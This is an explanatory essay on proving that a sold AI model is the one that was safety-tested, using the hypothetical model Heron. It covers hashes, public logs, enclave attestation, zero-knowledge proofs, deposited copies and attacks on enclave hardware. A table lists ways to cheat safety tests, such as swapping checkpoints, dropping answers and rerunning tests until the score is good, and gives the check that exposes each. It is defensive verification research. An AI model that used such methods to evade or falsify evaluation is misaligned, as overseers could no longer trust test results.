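A product like Heron has many files, so the developer would hash each one, list the hashes, and publish a single hash of the list. If someone changes one comma in the system prompt, the published hash no longer matches, and an inspector with the list can see that only the prompt has changed. The publication date must also be reliable, so the developer could publish the hash in a public log that accepts new entries but lets no one alter old ones.

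A hash alone can't show which model the testers used. Heron's developer could publish the genuine hash of one checkpoint, give the testers a different checkpoint and sell a third.

### How a trusted execution environment links the model to the result

A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, is an isolated part of a computer. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that an enclave encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. This protects the data even if an attacker controls the operating system. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave has loaded. Anyone can check the signature with a public key from the processor's maker.

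*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) shows how to run a safety test in an enclave when the developer won't reveal its weights and the auditor won't reveal the questions. The enclave starts from software that both sides can inspect. It creates a new encryption key and proves with an attestation that the key came from inside the enclave. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor the encrypted test. The enclave hashes both, runs the test and signs a statement that links the two hashes to the score. The statement goes into a public log.

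The design also covers the service that customers use. A second enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the log, and stops if they differ. Each answer a customer receives comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model and that model's score.

### From the first hash to an inspection in 2030

For Heron, the whole procedure might go as follows:

1. On March 1, 2027, the developer hashes Heron's weights, system prompt, scaffold, classifier and settings, and publishes the combined hash in the log.
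2. On March 8, the testers log a hash of their 200 requests and their grader. They keep the requests secret, but can't change them after seeing the answers.
3. On March 10, both sides load their files into an enclave on a machine that neither of them owns. The enclave logs the start of the test, runs it, and signs a statement containing both hashes, the score of 95% and a hash of the full transcript.
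4. On March 15, the developer deposits an encrypted copy of Heron with an independent holder, along with the encrypted transcript.
5. On April 1, Heron goes on sale. The service displays the combined hash and attaches a signed statement to each answer, and some customers save theirs.
6. In January 2029, the developer retires Heron and deletes its own copies.
7. In April 2030, a former employee claims that the developer sold a less cautious model than the one it tested. An inspector opens the deposit and hashes the files.

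If the deposit's hash matches the log entry from March 2027, the inspector has the files that the testers used. The inspector next compares that hash with the ones in the customers' signed statements. If they match too, the former employee is probably wrong. The inspector can then use a newer technique on Heron to find out whether the original test missed anything.

| Possible fraud | What prevents or exposes it |
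|---|---|
| Giving the inspector a different file from the one the developer named in 2027 | The published hash |
| Testing a specially cautious checkpoint and reporting the score for another | The enclave's statement linking the hash to the score |
| Altering or leaving out some of the answers | The hash of the full transcript |
| Repeating the test and publishing only the best score | Log entries for the start of every test |
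| Deleting the model before anyone can examine it | The deposit |
| Selling a different model from the one in the log | Signed answers from the service, or another check on what customers receive |

Neither design includes a log entry at the start of each test, so the proposal adds one. Without it, a developer could switch off the machine when a test was going badly and try again. Schnabl and colleagues don't try to prevent attacks that only stop their system from working. A developer could still run tests outside the enclave first and enter only its best variant, as researchers accused Meta of doing on LMArena.

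Tang's third step has two gaps. It covers only the released model, so a developer wouldn't have to deposit an early snapshot like the one that worried Apollo, even if the published safety report included that snapshot's results. Tang also suggests, as an example, opening the deposit once public models are ahead of it on every risk that developers track. This would keep a dangerous model out of public hands, but the inspector in 2030 might have to wait years for it. A second condition could let an inspector examine the model in private at any time before it is opened to the public.

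### How far enclaves have got

Schnabl and colleagues built their system on Amazon's cloud service and ran three standard tests of 500 prompts each. They used an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to four bits per number to fit in the enclave, where it produced 1.84 tokens per second. An uncompressed copy on a graphics processor, the kind of chip developers normally use, produced 202 tokens per second.

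They put the extra cost compared with a graphics processor at 21.7 times, but that figure matches their price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. They price the enclave itself at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the graphics processor at $0.12, which makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive. They expect a version that uses graphics processors with enclave features to reduce the overhead to about five times.

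Compression is a bigger problem for inspectors than cost is. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model. An enclave can certify that a developer made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two are equally safe. If customers get the full model, inspectors should test that one.

Newer systems can use graphics processors. *PAL*M* (2026) combines Intel processors with Nvidia's H100 to certify properties of large models. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services, describes working with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on tests that an auditor can run on a developer's weights, taking away only the results. TikTok's ManaTEE tool can run standard benchmarks on a private model.

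Reserve samples matter most for the most powerful models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that current enclave technology is typically unsuitable for these models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

The best evidence that a large developer would accept this kind of test came in August 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model, in which the questions stay hidden from the developer. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI, which works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. Tang links to AVERI's report on this pilot as an example of the second step. Google said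 it wanted to stop models from being prepared for the questions. To detect a switch of models with the same method, someone would also have to check which version customers received.

### Proving an answer without showing the weights

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could serve some of the same purposes without special hardware, and Tang suggests using them while the deposit is still closed. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. When the model answers a question, the developer produces a proof that the answer came from the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

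The proof works by turning the model's arithmetic into a very large set of equations. The checker tests random combinations of them, and a developer that had used different weights would almost certainly fail the check. Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check.

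That may be acceptable for a test. If each of Heron's 200 requests, together with its answer, fitted into one such proof, proving all 200 would take about 22 hours for a model of this size. A service with millions of customers could not add six minutes to every answer, but it could prove a random sample of answers afterwards.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much faster method. The developer commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and the checker asks to see the values along a path through the network. The resulting proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. It also contains the weights along that path, so a developer that answered many requests would gradually reveal parts of its model. Checking only some of the values also gives less certainty than a proof of the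 entire calculation.

*NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer of the model, so many computers can work on the proofs at once. The checker compares the commitment with the model's announced identity. Each proof is about 6.9 kilobytes, but the largest layers measured were 768 numbers wide, the same as in the smallest version of GPT-2, released in 2019.

The most recent figures are for a related problem, proving how a developer trained a model. In October, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reported that proving time for a 512-token challenge rose from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Encouragingly, the time grew much more slowly than the model. But some of the figures were estimated from fitted curves, and the 1.05-trillion-parameter model in the earlier storage example is about 80 times larger than the 13-billion-parameter one.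 *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

Developers themselves have reason to want such checks, because an intruder or a dishonest employee could also replace a model. An October 19, 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a prototype that runs on Anthropic's live service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic and found one rare, harmless fault. It now calls the project "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because it thinks it can get enough assurance without formal proofs.

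This is probably the closest any developer has come to ensuring that the model on sale is the model in the log. But it is an internal security measure. It would give customers a check on Anthropic only if an outsider could verify the signatures and knew which weights the testers had used.

### Who should hold the copy

Tang doesn't specify who should hold the deposit. The holder needs to be independent of the developer, protect the model from theft, and be able to run it or get it to someone who can, but no candidate does well on all three.

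| Holder | Independence | Added risk of theft | Ability to run the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None | Low | Good |
| An outside evaluator | Fairly good, but it may depend on the developer for work and access | High | Poor for the largest models |
| A government institute | Good towards the developer, less so towards the government | Moderate, because it attracts foreign spies | Good in a few countries |
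| A commercial escrow agent | Fairly good, though the developer probably pays | Low if it holds an encrypted file without the key | Poor |
| The developer, with an outsider holding the hash | Good for identity checks, but the developer could still lose the file | Low | Good |

These ratings are judgements. An outside evaluator is the most obvious choice to keep the model because it ran the test, and the FDA likewise requires a laboratory that runs a bioequivalence study to keep the reserve samples. But evaluators are often small, and protecting weights is different work from testing them. *Position* (2025) notes that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that a developer may limit access even among its own staff.

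*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks of giving evaluators more access. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and evaluators who work for several developers could accidentally pass one developer's knowledge to another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues consider such leaks unlikely and think companies can manage them with measures used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and visits to the developer's own site.

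Their most useful point for reserve samples is that evaluators need stable access to the same model even after newer versions replace it, because otherwise nobody can independently repeat a test. The developer could provide this access without handing over the weights, by keeping the model on its own computers and letting evaluators send it questions or examine it through a controlled connection. This arrangement depends on the developer's cooperation, which an inspector investigating fraud might not have.

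A government institute can be better equipped, and the UK's AISI already runs demanding tests on unreleased models. But a government might want to use a model with strong hacking abilities for its own purposes, and a developer in one country may not trust another country's institute. Secrecy is also a problem. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised the White House's evaluation framework because the public doesn't know what the government tests or what it finds. If the same office also held the models in secret, outsiders would have to trust the government's word instead of the developer's.

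Commercial escrow agents already store source code for customers who worry that a software supplier will go bankrupt. They know how to follow release conditions, but few would have the processors or engineers to run a large model. They are best suited to storing an encrypted file and handing it over when an inspector shows the right authorization.

The agent can't look inside the encrypted file to check that it contains Heron. An enclave can solve this by hashing the original weights, encrypting them, hashing the encrypted file and signing a statement that links the two hashes. The agent can then confirm that it has the right file without being able to use it. Someone other than the agent must hold the key, and the developer shouldn't have the only copy, in case it loses or destroys the key.

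### Can inspectors trust the hardware?

Enclaves depend on chips that researchers keep finding ways to attack. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) lists a series of flaws in the enclave features of AMD and Intel processors, and notes that Nvidia's design isn't meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two practical attacks from 2025 in which someone attaches a device to a machine's memory and extracts secrets from the enclave. If those secrets included the signing key, the attacker could forge a test result. Preventing these attacks would require changes to the processors.

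Software around the enclave can also be at fault. An attestation shows which software the enclave loaded, but not whether that software is secure. The security company Trail of Bits audited a WhatsApp service that runs AI models in enclaves and found a weakness that could have let an attacker read users' messages while the attestation still appeared valid. Meta fixed the weakness, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

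*TEE Anchor* points out that the physical attacks require access to the machine, so a well-guarded data centre offers good protection. This works against outsiders, but in a safety test the developer may be the one with a motive to cheat, and it may employ the guards. Someone else should therefore own the machine, which is harder than it sounds because some of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models.

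Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers. People could then choose which maker's attestation to trust, and a cheater would have to defeat every system to fool someone who compared all the attestations. But each added system holds a copy of the model, so a flaw in any of them could leak the weights.

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, proposes recording the data that pass through the network and repeating some of the calculations on separate machines. This avoids relying on a chip that both sides trust. Small, simple devices do the hashing and comparing, because people can inspect them more thoroughly than a large processor. The design still needs guards and inspectors to make sure the devices are genuine and correctly installed.

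A deposited model also helps if the signed score turns out to be unreliable. If researchers discover in 2029 that the enclave used for Heron's test was insecure in 2027, the score becomes much weaker evidence, but the inspector can still run the test on the deposited copy. A very different result would be a reason to suspect the original score.

### Trade secrets, shared vaults and weekly updates

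Developers may object that even a limited inspection could reveal how their models work. Charnock and colleagues agree that evaluators with detailed access can sometimes infer a model's size and architecture. An enclave reduces this risk if it releases only a score, but then the auditor can't see individual answers, and Tang wants complete transcripts. A compromise would be to publish the score and a hash of the transcript, and keep the transcript encrypted unless an investigation needs it. The developer and auditor would have to agree on the test software first, since a malicious test could otherwise copy the weights into its results.

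A single vault holding every developer's weights would be a very attractive target for thieves. It would be safer to have several holders each store a few encrypted files, particularly if the keys were kept elsewhere.

The safest alternative is for the developer to keep the weights while an outsider holds the hash. This adds no new place to steal the weights from, and the developer already has the computers to run them. If the developer hands over a different file, the outsider will notice because the hash won't match. But a hash can't restore a file that the developer has deleted.

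Regular checks can reduce that weakness. The developer encrypts the stored file, divides it into blocks and hashes each one, and the outsider keeps the hashes. Once a month, the outsider asks for some blocks at random and checks them against the hashes. The outsider would see only encrypted data. Even if only 1% of the blocks were missing, a check of 459 random blocks would find at least one of them 99% of the time. If the developer failed a check without a good reason, a regulator could disregard the safety result that depended on the file, as the FDA can when a laboratory has no samples.

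Frequent updates make all of this harder, especially the testing. A developer that changes Heron's system prompt every week would publish 52 combined hashes a year, with almost no effort. It would store the weights once and add each new prompt as a small text file. Testing 52 versions thoroughly would be much harder. The EU's Code of Practice gives outside evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly in that time.

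A developer could instead repeat a short set of tests after a small change and the full set after a large one. Each version's log entry would name the last fully tested version and list the files that have changed since. Customers would often find that they were using a version nobody had fully tested. That is already true of many AI products, but customers now have no way of knowing.
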